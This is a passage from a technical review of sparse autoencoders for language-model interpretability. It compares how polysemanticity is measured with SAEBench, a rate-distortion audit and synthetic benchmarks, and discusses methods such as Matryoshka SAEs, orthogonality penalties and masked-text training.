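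The accounts differ most on pairs that coincide less often than chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider negative mixing especially harmful because negative correlations are so common in language, but the least-squares formula suggests a limit on this harm. The share s can't fall below −P(B given not A). If "Harry Potter" is present on one in 10,000 tokens without French poetry, a French poetry latent that never fires alongside "Harry Potter" would subtract at most 0.0001 of that concept. Subtracting a common concept could noticeably distort a latent, but rare concepts would do so only if thousands of these tiny components added up.

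## Measuring polysemanticity when the true concepts are unknown

P compares every latent's direction with every true concept direction, and nobody has a full list of those concept directions for a language model. A linear probe can estimate the direction of one labeled concept, such as "starts with S", but computing P requires all of them. A latent that matches none of the probed directions might blend several concepts or match a single concept that nobody has labeled.

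Researchers therefore use substitute metrics, which often rank SAEs differently. Mencattini and colleagues propose using the tradeoff to judge these metrics. They argue that a faithful metric should show more polysemanticity in SAEs that have both a lower rate and a lower distortion. When they checked the metrics in *SAEBench*, none clearly did. However, the result depends heavily on which SAEs are compared, and even the true P can fail the check.

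### What the SAEBench metrics measure

*SAEBench* scores SAEs on reconstruction and on seven other tests:

| Test | What it does |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will |
| Sparse probing | Trains a classifier for a labeled concept, such as a text's language, on only the one to five most relevant latents |
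| Absorption | Measures how much of a first-letter direction comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter |
| RAVEL | Swaps latents to change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same |
| Unlearning | Suppresses latents related to dangerous biology and checks that the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removes latents for gender from a classifier that has confused gender with profession, and measures how much its accuracy recovers |
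| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removes the latents for one class and compares the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to the others |

None of these tests compares a latent's direction with a complete set of concepts. Most cover no more than a few dozen labeled concepts, so they examine only a small fraction of each SAE's latents. Automated interpretability samples 1,000 latents and needs no labels, but it measures whether a latent is easy to describe.

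Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. Wider SAEs generally reconstructed better and scored higher on automated interpretability, but absorption got worse with width, and most designs also did worse on SCR. The effect of sparsity also varied by test. A lower L0 often helped interpretability, while a higher L0 reduced absorption and improved RAVEL and TPP scores. Which of these SAEs counts as the least polysemantic therefore depends on which test one trusts.

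### A test based on the tradeoff

The audit by Mencattini and colleagues begins with a set of trained SAEs. Each has a rate R, a distortion D and a metric's estimate of its polysemanticity, written P̂. The audit looks for pairs in which SAE i is at least as good as SAE j on both rate and distortion, and better on at least one. In such a pair, they expect SAE i to be at least as polysemantic as SAE j. The violation rate V is the share of these pairs in which the metric gives the opposite order:

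V = (number of these pairs with P̂ᵢ < P̂ⱼ) / (number of these pairs)

They say that a faithful metric has V = 0 and a random one has V = 1/2.

Their second measure uses all the SAEs at once. It ranks them by rate and by distortion, adds the two ranks, and correlates the sum with the metric:

ρ = −corr(rank(R) + rank(D), P̂)

ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values. Because of the minus sign, ρ is near +1 if polysemanticity falls as rate and distortion rise together.

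Here is an invented example with three SAEs and two metrics, X and Y:

| SAE | L0 | Distortion | P̂ by X | P̂ by Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 160 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

SAE 1 is better than SAE 2 on both rate and distortion, so this pair counts toward V. SAE 3 has the highest rate and the lowest distortion, so neither of its pairs counts. V is 0 for metric X, which rates SAE 1 as more polysemantic than SAE 2, and 1 for metric Y, which rates it as less polysemantic. The rate and distortion ranks of SAEs 1, 2 and 3 sum to 3, 5 and 4, which gives a ρ of +1 for X and −1 for Y.

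### Results on Gemma

The audit takes its SAEs and their scores from *SAEBench*. It covers TopK SAEs and ReLU SAEs trained on Gemma:

| Metric | V, TopK | ρ, TopK | V, ReLU | ρ, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| Unlearning | 0.76 | −0.54 | 0.79 | −0.43 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.86 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 0.61 | −0.15 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
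| TPP | 0.53 | +0.13 | 0.86 | −0.49 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.52 | +0.11 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
| Absorption | 0.48 | +0.18 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| Splitting | 0.44 | +0.21 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | +0.19 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

(Splitting is probably the number of main latents that the absorption test finds for each letter.)

In the audit, automated interpretability misorders almost nine in ten pairs on TopK SAEs. Mencattini and colleagues find this striking because it is by far the most expensive metric in the suite. They conclude that only sparse probing and splitting agree with the tradeoff, and only weakly. The results are worse on ReLU SAEs, where every metric except splitting has a V well above 1/2, and every ρ, including splitting's, is negative.

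Weak agreement is hard to distinguish from none. The paper says that only sparse probing and splitting have a V below 1/2 and a positive ρ on TopK, but absorption also meets both conditions, with a reported V of 0.48 and ρ of +0.18. The positive correlations may be noise. The paper gives no error bars and doesn't say how many SAEs it used. With 18 SAEs, the ρ of a metric unrelated to rate and distortion would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.24. It would take about 100 SAEs to distinguish a ρ of 0.2 from chance. The ρ of −0.68 for automated interpretability is much harder to dismiss as noise.

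The introduction also promises results for SAEs trained on GPT-2, but the May 2026 version of the paper contains none.

### Why the true P can fail the audit

Mencattini and colleagues derive their criterion from the monotonicity theorem. Under this theorem, loosening the limits on rate and distortion can't raise the lowest achievable polysemanticity. But the same holds for any number assigned to an SAE, so every metric, even a useless one, meets the condition the theorem imposes.

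V tests a different condition, because it compares individual trained SAEs instead of the best ones available. The true P can fail this test. Suppose A appears alone on 10% of inputs, B alone on another 10%, and both together on a further 10%. One SAE has separate latents for A and B. Another has the mixed latents from the discussion of high L0, A − 0.2B and B − 0.2A. These can reconstruct every input exactly, but only if both fire whenever either concept is present.

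| Decoder directions | R | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| A − 0.2B and B − 0.2A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.04 |

The first SAE has a lower rate, the same distortion and a lower P, so the audit counts a violation. With only these two SAEs, the true P would get V = 1, the worst possible score. This is consistent with the theorem, since it only means the second SAE is not the best one available at its rate and distortion.

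One could still expect SAEs that do better on both rate and distortion to be more polysemantic overall, even though the theorem doesn't require it. Mencattini and colleagues could have checked this with their synthetic sweep of 20 concepts, where they knew the true P, but they don't report the V or ρ that the true P would have received. Without those numbers, it's hard to know how bad a V of 0.89 is.

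The paper cautiously presents the audit as "evidence of misalignment in current evaluations", not as a measurement of interpretability itself. But it also claims that the criterion can rule out metrics that don't track polysemanticity at all, which the two-latent example shows is false.

### Comparing narrow SAEs with wide ones

The choice of SAEs to compare matters even more than the theorem suggests. Suppose a researcher trains TopK SAEs of one width at six values of L0, and the error falls steadily as L0 rises. In any pair, one SAE has the lower rate and the other has the lower distortion, so V has no pairs to count. Every SAE's rate and distortion ranks add up to 7, so ρ is undefined. The audit therefore provides no information when the SAEs come from a single class and distortion always falls as rate rises.

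The pairs that count must come from somewhere else, most likely from differences in width. The paper doesn't specify which widths it pooled. If it used all three from *SAEBench*, the six target values of L0 give 18 pairs of TopK SAEs with the same L0 but different widths. The wider SAE in each pair would normally have the lower error. A wider SAE may also have lower error than a narrower one with a higher L0, which would add more pairs of the same kind. V would then mostly measure how often a metric rates the wider SAE as less polysemantic.

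This would explain the result for automated interpretability, which rises with width in every design that *SAEBench* tested. It would also explain the high V for SCR on ReLU SAEs, because ReLU was one of the two designs whose SCR scores improved when the width increased from 16,000 to 65,000 latents.

The theorem makes no prediction about such pairs unless the class includes SAEs of every width, and even then it concerns only the best of them. Wider SAEs tend to show less feature hedging and more feature absorption, so their true P could be higher or lower, and a metric that rates them as less polysemantic might be right.

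Width doesn't explain everything in the table. Absorption got worse with width in nearly every design, so it should have produced few violations, but its V is 0.48 on TopK and 0.77 on ReLU. This is hard to resolve because the paper doesn't say how it converted the scores into polysemanticity values. The pool may also have included partly trained SAEs. *SAEBench* scored its 16,000-latent SAEs of the two designs in the audit, TopK and ReLU, at several points during training. An SAE's error falls during training, so any metric that improved with training would produce violations.

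### Tests with known concepts

A more direct check is to test a metric on data whose concepts are known. *SynthSAEBench*, the synthetic benchmark with 16,384 concepts described earlier, was built for this kind of test. The concepts' base frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%. About two-thirds of the concepts belong to 128 family trees, in which siblings never appear together. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well.

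Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on synthetic data at L0 values from 15 to 45. They scored decoder directions by MCC and used F1 to measure how well each latent detects its closest concept. Matryoshka SAEs had good latents but poor reconstruction, and matching-pursuit SAEs showed the reverse. The same contrast appears in SAEs trained on language models, which suggests that the synthetic data shares some relevant properties with real activations.

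They also varied the strength of the correlations between concepts. Stronger correlations let the SAEs explain more of the variance but lowered their F1 scores. We would expect this if SAEs reduce their error by mixing concepts that occur together, although the change in F1 was small. They didn't report P, which they could have computed from the same directions.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used this data to test the metrics themselves. (He is also an author of both benchmarks.) The main set contained 35 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs and seven L0 values. He added a perfect oracle, whose decoder directions were the 4,096 most common concepts and whose activations were exactly right. He also added three broken SAEs:

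- one with random weights
- one with random weights and a threshold adjusted to give a realistic L0
- one trained normally, but with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents.

For each SAE, he ran synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A probing task might be to detect whether concept 1,347 is present, or whether concepts 17 and 1,098 are both present. As a control, some tasks used rare concepts that a 4,096-latent SAE probably has no room for, because a good metric shouldn't track the SAE's quality on those tasks.

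The table shows how well the scores of the 35 trained SAEs correlated with their MCC. For sparse probing, the two columns are for classifiers that use 1 and 16 latents. For TPP and SCR, they are for removing 10 and 500 latents.

| Test | Fewer latents | More latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single concepts | +0.70 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of concepts | +0.48 | +0.87 |
| Sparse probing, single concepts too rare for the SAE | +0.01 | +0.19 |
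| TPP | −0.03 | +0.60 |
| TPP, concepts too rare for the SAE | +0.42 | +0.71 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked the ground truth best. Its main weakness is saturation. With 16 latents, accuracy on single concepts exceeded 99% for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP had no correlation with the truth at its usual setting of 10 latents, and did better on the concepts that the SAE was supposed to lack. SCR looks reasonable at the same setting, but it ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 across tests that changed how often concepts appeared or how much they varied in strength. Each of those tests used only five trained SAEs, so the extremes are unreliable.

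Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so they couldn't take part. For these, the broken SAEs give some indirect evidence. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and also made a random SAE with nearly the same L0:

| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (5 latents) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
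| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR (10 latents) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP (10 latents) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder didn't change sparse probing or automated interpretability scores, because these depend only on when latents fire. P and MCC wouldn't change either, since shuffling leaves the same set of directions in the dictionary, so this isn't necessarily a flaw in a measure of polysemanticity. But scores that don't depend on the decoder can miss mixing that affects only the decoder. In absorption, for instance, the "bird" latent still fires on birds and is easy to describe, while its decoder direction also contains "animal".

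The random SAE's score of 0.694 on automated interpretability is another reason to treat a high score as weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's concepts. *SAEBench* reports a similar result for SAEs trained on a language model with random weights. They scored only slightly lower on automated interpretability than SAEs trained on the finished model, but much lower on sparse probing.

### How the two rankings of metrics compare

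Chanin also repeated each test on the same SAEs with different random seeds and followed the scores of other SAEs through training. Scores on the larger version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, varied by only 0.2% between seeds, while scores on TPP with 10 latents varied by 39%. Scores on TPP and SCR with 500 latents removed got worse as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

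Smaller differences between SAEs were hard to detect with almost any metric. In a test of four Matryoshka SAE variants, each trained from three seeds, only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL disentanglement and two versions of the larger sparse probing test.

Here are his results next to the audit's:

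| Metric | V on TopK | Correlation with MCC | Chanin's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | +0.48 to +0.87 | Report |
| TPP (10 latents) | 0.53 | −0.03 | Avoid |
| SCR (10 latents) | 0.61 | +0.65 | Avoid |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.73 | Not tested | Report |
| Automated interpretability | 0.89 | Not tested | Report |

Both studies rank sparse probing first, which is the best reason to prefer it among the current metrics. They disagree on most of the other metrics. The audit rates TPP above SCR, while in Chanin's study SCR tracked the truth better at the usual setting. The largest disagreement is over automated interpretability and RAVEL disentanglement. Chanin recommends both because their scores are fairly repeatable and improve with training, but the audit ranks them among the worst.

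Part of this disagreement comes from the criteria. Chanin requires a metric to improve as an SAE trains. Training a TopK SAE lowers its distortion while its rate, measured by L0, stays about the same. If a metric rates a later version of the SAE as purer than an earlier one, it passes his test, but that rating counts as a violation in the audit. He is surely right about the beginning of training, when the latents point in random directions and match no concept. The audit's criterion makes more sense once the latents are close to the concepts, since further reductions in distortion may then come from mixing concepts.

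Neither study shows whether automated interpretability or RAVEL tracks polysemanticity. The audit would penalize both metrics for giving wider SAEs higher scores, even if those scores were correct, and Chanin couldn't compare either metric with known concepts.

### Measuring how well latents separate concepts

Some researchers instead measure how a latent responds to different labeled classes of text. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) began by finding the 80 neurons or latents with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech, and counting how many were shared by all four. About 38% were shared in Gemma-2-2B itself, compared with about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 latents.

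A latent may fire for two classes but at very different strengths, so they also built a score from the full distribution of its activations. Let fᵢ be the distribution of a latent's activations on class i, let H be entropy, and let k be the number of classes. The score for one latent is

√( [H(average of the fᵢ) − average of the H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

This is 0 if the latent responds identically to every class and 1 if the distributions never overlap. They average it over all latents:

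| Dataset | Gemma's neurons | SAE, 16,000 latents, L0 of 116 | SAE, 65,000 latents, L0 of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The wider SAE has fewer active latents and separates the classes better on every dataset. It probably also has lower reconstruction error, but this comparison doesn't include that figure. If its error is lower, the audit would count this real pair as a violation five times. These violations could mean that the score is misleading, or that the wider SAE really is less polysemantic.

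The score may be misleading. Fereidouni and colleagues give a latent a 1 whenever all its activations belong to one class, even if it has only a few. Latents in the wider SAE fire on about 0.14% of tokens on average, compared with 0.71% in the narrower one, so more of them are likely to get a 1 this way. The classes are also much broader than concepts. A latent that mixes football and tennis would perfectly separate sports news from the other classes, while a monosemantic latent for proper nouns would fire on every topic and score badly.

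The score is useful for predicting how precisely one class can be suppressed without affecting the others. Across SAEs and ordinary neurons in two models, the correlation was 0.77 when the researchers suppressed activations only partially. But this shows that the score measures how well those classes are separated, which is not the same as having one concept per latent.

Words with several meanings allow a finer test, since an SAE should use different latents for different senses of "bank". Minegishi and colleagues built an evaluation on such words in 2025. Fereidouni and colleagues object that such evaluations mainly test whether a latent is active for a concept and don't measure how strongly it responds.

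Other measures don't need labels. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes one for images, the MonoSemanticity score, which checks whether the images that activate a latent resemble each other according to a separate vision model. The paper also proposes a score that needs neither labels nor a separate model.

Judging a latent by how similar the inputs that activate it are could catch one that fires on both cat faces and car fronts, but it is poorly suited to the mixing that co-occurrence produces. If a latent for A + B fires only when both concepts are present, the inputs that activate it resemble each other. The latent would look monosemantic, although it contributes 1/2 to P. Automated interpretability has the same weakness, because "red triangle" is as easy to describe as "red".

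## Ways to reduce polysemanticity and what they cost

The simplest ways to reduce polysemanticity are to give the SAE more latents or to let more of them fire. In the earlier absorption example, the parent appears alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on another 5%.

| Latents | R | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: parent + 0.24 child | 0.25 | 0.038 | 0.05 |
| Two: parent without child, and parent + child | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
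| Two: parent, and child | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a second latent removes the error without raising the rate, but it replaces hedging with absorption, so P rises from 0.05 to 0.25. A higher rate allows the clean dictionary in the last row, but nothing in the training loss favors that dictionary.

In language models, raising L0 also makes explanations longer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated an L0 of about 200 for one layer of Gemma. At that value, a person would have to read about 200 latents to explain a single token.

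### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima, Karvonen and Nanda proposed the Matryoshka SAE in 2025. Like the Russian dolls it is named after, it contains smaller versions of itself. Its encoder and decoder are ordinary, but training works differently:

1. Put the latents in a fixed order and choose nested groups, such as the first 128, the first 512 and so on up to the full width.
2. Encode the input.
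3. Rebuild the input from each group separately, ignoring all latents outside it.
4. Add up the errors of all the groups, along with any sparsity penalties.

Without a sparsity penalty, the loss is

sum over groups m of βₘ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. In the standard version every weight βₘ is 1.

The smallest group has to rebuild the input on its own, so training tends to put common, general concepts there. Suppose this group contains only the parent latent in the example above. If the latent is clean, the group misses the child on 5% of inputs, for an error of 0.05. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent, the parent latent does not fire on those inputs and the group misses both concepts, for an error of 0.10. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now raises the inner group's loss.

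The drawback is that the inner group is itself a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. A simple calculation shows how much. Let q be the share of the parent's occurrences that include the child, and suppose the parent latent fires at strength 1 whenever the parent is present. Its decoder direction includes a share s of the child. The child has its own latent in the full SAE, which has weight 1, while the inner group has weight β. Per occurrence of the parent, the loss is

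β[(1 − q)s² + q(1 − s)²] + (1 − q)s²

which is lowest at

s = βq / (1 − q + β)

With q = 0.2, the parent latent includes 11% of the child at β = 1 and 5% at β = 0.25. Hedging disappears at β = 0, but then nothing in the loss discourages absorption.

Chanin and colleagues therefore proposed tuning the weights so that the opposite effects of hedging and absorption on the parent latent's encoder roughly cancel. They tested this on a parent feature present on 25% of inputs, with three children that each appeared on 15% of the inputs containing the parent. The inner group had one latent, which hedged when only the inner loss shaped it and absorbed when there was no inner loss. At β = 0.25 the SAE was nearly perfect. However, training started from the correct solution, so the result shows that the balanced loss keeps an SAE close to that solution, which is easier than finding it.

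No single weight works for every child. When the three children had frequencies of 2%, 20% and 50%, the best weight was about 0.17, and it left slight hedging of the most common child and slight absorption of the rarest. By the formula, the parent latent at that weight should include about 13% of the most common child but only 0.3% of the rarest, which explains the difference in hedging.

BatchTopK SAEs were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b with groups of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40, using ten seeds per setting. The full SAE had a weight of 1, and each smaller group had the weight of the next larger one times a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the smallest group a weight of 0.32, beat both extremes on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation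 (TPP), and still scored well on absorption.

Unlike the other metrics, spurious correlation removal (SCR) improved at higher multipliers. Chanin and colleagues couldn't fully explain why SCR and TPP disagreed, since the two are supposed to measure the same thing. Chanin later found both metrics unreliable in tests on synthetic data, so the sparse probing result is the best evidence for balancing.

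Matryoshka SAEs have cleaner latents but higher distortion, because the error of the full reconstruction is only one of several that training minimizes. They also need about 50% more compute, according to Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) in *OrtSAE*.

### Penalizing overlapping directions

Korznikov and colleagues designed OrtSAE to get similar benefits with less computation. Absorption makes decoder directions more similar. Even if the parent and child concepts are orthogonal, a latent for the parent and a latent for parent + child have a cosine similarity of 0.71. OrtSAE finds each latent's most similar neighbor, squares their cosine similarity, and adds the average of these squares to the loss. To save computation, it compares latents only within random blocks of 8,192.

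In SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the penalty reduced absorption by 65% and composite latents such as "red square" by 15% compared with traditional SAEs. The penalized SAEs explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK SAEs but about 2% more than Matryoshka SAEs.

As with decoder pairwise cosine similarity, low overlap doesn't guarantee clean latents, because blends of concepts can be orthogonal to each other. The penalty also does little to reduce hedging, since a latent that mixes in a concept with no latent of its own may not overlap with any other latent. Concepts in superposition do overlap, so a strong penalty could push correct latents away from their concepts. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) adds that training dynamics should make an SAE separate directions that are often active together, not all directions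 equally. The encoder's biases and scaling can handle some of the remaining interference.

A more selective penalty comes from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*. It is the average over latents i of

ρᵢ²(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

where j is the latent most similar to i, ρᵢ is their cosine (or zero if negative), and ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations across a batch. So the penalty is largest for similar latents that are both very active. The abstract describes it as a penalty on similar latents that fire together, but the formula doesn't depend on whether they fire on the same inputs. That is useful, because fully absorbed parents and their children never do.

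To see why the batch matters, take 100 inputs from the parent-child example, with decoder directions of length 1.

| Latents | Sum of activations (L1) | ‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, and child | 30 | 7.24 |
| One-third absorbed | 28.6 | 7.07 |
| Fully absorbed | 27.1 | 7.63 |

Unlike L1, the batch norms penalize full absorption the most. They also penalize partial absorption slightly less than no absorption, which is why Jin and colleagues' guarantee is conditional. In their SAEs, the condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs. In the example, the factor ρᵢ² removes this advantage of partial absorption because it is zero when the latents are orthogonal.

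The comparison used five runs of each method on the same layer of Gemma, at an L0 of 100. The KL score measures how closely the language model's predictions match its original ones when reconstructions replace its activations, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Method | Absorption | Similarity to nearest latent | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
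| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

C²R cut absorption by about two-thirds with no loss in the KL score. The KL score isn't squared error, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how much distortion increased. If squared error didn't get worse either, then ordinary training had failed to find the best SAE available. Jin and colleagues also chose the strongest penalty that didn't hurt reconstruction, and doubling that penalty did hurt it. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the KL score fell from 0.9889 to 0.9874 in a single run.

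In the Gemma comparison, Matryoshka has lower absorption than C²R, and the difference between C²R and OrtSAE is within the margin of error, although the paper reports that C²R is consistently best. The similarity column is weak evidence for either penalty because both directly reduce similarity.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) penalizes a decoder direction if a second SAE can rebuild it from a few shared components. This can detect blends that pairwise similarity understates. For instance, an equal blend of four orthogonal concepts has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each concept, but the four together rebuild it exactly.

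### Reweighting the reconstruction error

An SAE can also represent concepts incorrectly when all its directions are correct. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an SAE with tied weights, no biases and no sparsity penalty, applied to independent concepts in superposition.

In one example from Cui and colleagues, three concepts share two dimensions. The first concept has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If the three concepts have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the opposed pair mostly cancels out, leaving the activation (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right directions produces the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). It reconstructs the activation perfectly and its P is 0, but the code gives the second concept a fifth of its true strength and the third a strength of zero. Cui and colleagues call these effects feature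 shrinking and feature vanishing. Neither occurs when only one concept is present, so recovery is exact if concepts are extremely sparse.

They also give a closed-form solution but overstate when it holds. They claim that the true concept directions minimize the error whenever the overlapping concepts form opposed pairs or polygons and the SAE has at least as many latents as concepts. For a counterexample, suppose three concepts form a triangle in two dimensions and the SAE has four latents, one in each direction along each axis. With ReLU, this SAE reconstructs every possible activation exactly, whereas the true directions leave an error when two concepts are present. So without a limit on active latents, minimizing the error can favor the wrong directions, much as it does when L0 is too high.

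One remedy is to multiply the error in each dimension of the activation by a weight before squaring it, with smaller weights for dimensions that many concepts share. Nobody knows which dimensions those are in a language model, so the method uses variance as a stand-in, on the grounds that monosemantic neurons fire rarely but vary widely in strength. If the weight equals the variance, the same error counts four times as much in a dimension with twice the variance.

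On synthetic data with 200 concepts in 20 dimensions, reweighting recovered the concepts' strengths more accurately when the concepts were not very sparse, with similar reconstruction error. On Pythia-160M, it raised automated interpretability scores in all 12 layers, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points (3.8 on average).

The Pythia result is weak evidence of lower polysemanticity, since even SAEs with random weights can score fairly well on automated interpretability. The main results also don't include reconstruction error for these SAEs. Weighting the error can't improve the best achievable distortion and may worsen it, because no SAE can have a lower ordinary error than the one that minimizes it.

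### Does the remedy have to be in the data?

Mencattini and colleagues give two different answers on how to reduce polysemanticity. After their three-concept analysis, they write that reducing it without raising rate or distortion requires changing the training distribution, "not the architecture or the optimizer". In their conclusion, they instead call for a combination of architectures, optimization and data, and say that data has received too little attention.

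The second answer fits their theorems better. Since the theorems concern only the best SAEs in a fixed class on fixed data, they leave room for better training, and a new architecture changes the class itself. Even a decoder bias can improve all three quantities at once. Take an SAE with one latent and two independent concepts, present on 25% and 20% of inputs:

| Best SAE with one latent | R | D | P |
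|---|---|---|---|
| Without a decoder bias | 0.40 | 0.169 | 0.28 |
| With a decoder bias | 0.25 | 0.160 | 0 |

The data is the same in both rows. Mencattini and colleagues' toy model rules out this improvement by setting all biases to zero.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) makes a more ambitious change to the architecture by giving each general latent its own set of 16 or 64 more specific ones. A penalty discourages overlap between the encoder direction of one general latent and the decoder direction of another. The paper reports better reconstruction than a standard SAE, so the rate-distortion curve of standard SAEs doesn't limit all methods of explaining activations.

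Sometimes, however, the data is the obstacle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two concepts always occur together, no training objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. A single latent always reconstructs their sum exactly, and the activations contain no evidence of how to divide that sum between the two concepts.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from *SynthSAEBench* that the bottleneck is in SAE architectures and training rather than in the linear representation hypothesis. Their SAEs fail even on data built entirely from linear concepts, so nonlinear concepts can't be the only reason SAEs fail on language models. Data also matters in their benchmark, since stronger correlations slightly lowered the F1 scores.

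One goal is an SAE that recovers concepts cleanly even when it has fewer latents than there are concepts. This may be achievable, but the theorems suggest that such an SAE will often have a higher error than one of the same width whose latents mix concepts. Matryoshka SAEs, which recovered concepts best in the benchmark, fit this pattern.

### Training on altered data

Changing the training data can make latents less polysemantic, but it doesn't remove the resulting increase in rate and distortion on the original data. In the earlier example of A, B and C, the merged dictionary has a distortion of 0.10 and a monosemantic pair has 0.30. If researchers resample the data so that A and B coincide on only 10% of inputs, merging no longer lowers the error, and training should favor the monosemantic pair. On the original activations, however, that pair still has a distortion of 0.30 and a higher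 rate than the merged dictionary. Mencattini and colleagues' claim that new data can reduce polysemanticity without increasing rate or distortion holds only if both are measured on the new data.

Someone may still accept this tradeoff, but resampling requires knowing which concepts each input contains, which for a language model is what the SAE is meant to identify. Even with labels, 16,384 concepts form about 134 million pairs, and separating one pair may make another occur together more often. Resampling also can't break up a strict hierarchy, so absorption still uses one fewer active latent whenever the child concept appears.

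Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried a method that needs no labels. They replaced each token with "…" at 30% probability, ran the altered text through the language model, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. The random gaps in the context are meant to weaken the usual co-occurrence of concepts.

They applied this to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents. On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, absorption fell at all four values of L0 they tested. The results on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B were mixed (on the absorption score, higher means less absorption):

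| L0 | Absorption score, ordinary text | Absorption score, masked text | Variance explained, ordinary text | Variance explained, masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| 40 | 97.4 | 98.8 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| 80 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| 160 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 69.9% | 71.1% |

Masking helped most when few latents could fire and did slight harm at the two highest values of L0. The paper gives no error bars, so some of these differences may be noise. On Pythia at an L0 of 20, more masking further reduced both absorption and the variance explained. Masking half of the tokens raised the absorption score from 86.1 to 89.6 (higher means less absorption) and lowered the variance explained from 72.2% to 69.5%.

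If these scores come from unmasked text, as is standard for such benchmarks, SAEs trained on moderately masked text describe ordinary activations about as well as SAEs trained without masking. Classifiers built on their latents also did somewhat better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but still worse than classifiers that used the raw activations.

It's less clear that masking works by breaking up co-occurrence. The absorption test uses first letters, and masking can't separate "short" from "starts with S" because it either keeps the word, along with both concepts, or removes it. The benefit might come from the added noise instead. A control that adds noise while preserving co-occurrence could distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't describe one.

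Another option is to compare SAEs trained on different collections of text. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports evidence that such SAEs recover shared features. If a merged latent depends on a co-occurrence found in only one collection, it shouldn't appear in SAEs trained on the others. This comparison wouldn't detect latents that merge concepts which occur together in every collection.

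*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes changing the language model instead of its input. Researchers trained an SAE with nearly orthogonal decoder directions, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model to predict text using only the SAE's reconstructions at that point. The adapted model can compensate for information the SAE loses, but the SAE then explains the adapted model, which may represent concepts differently from the original.
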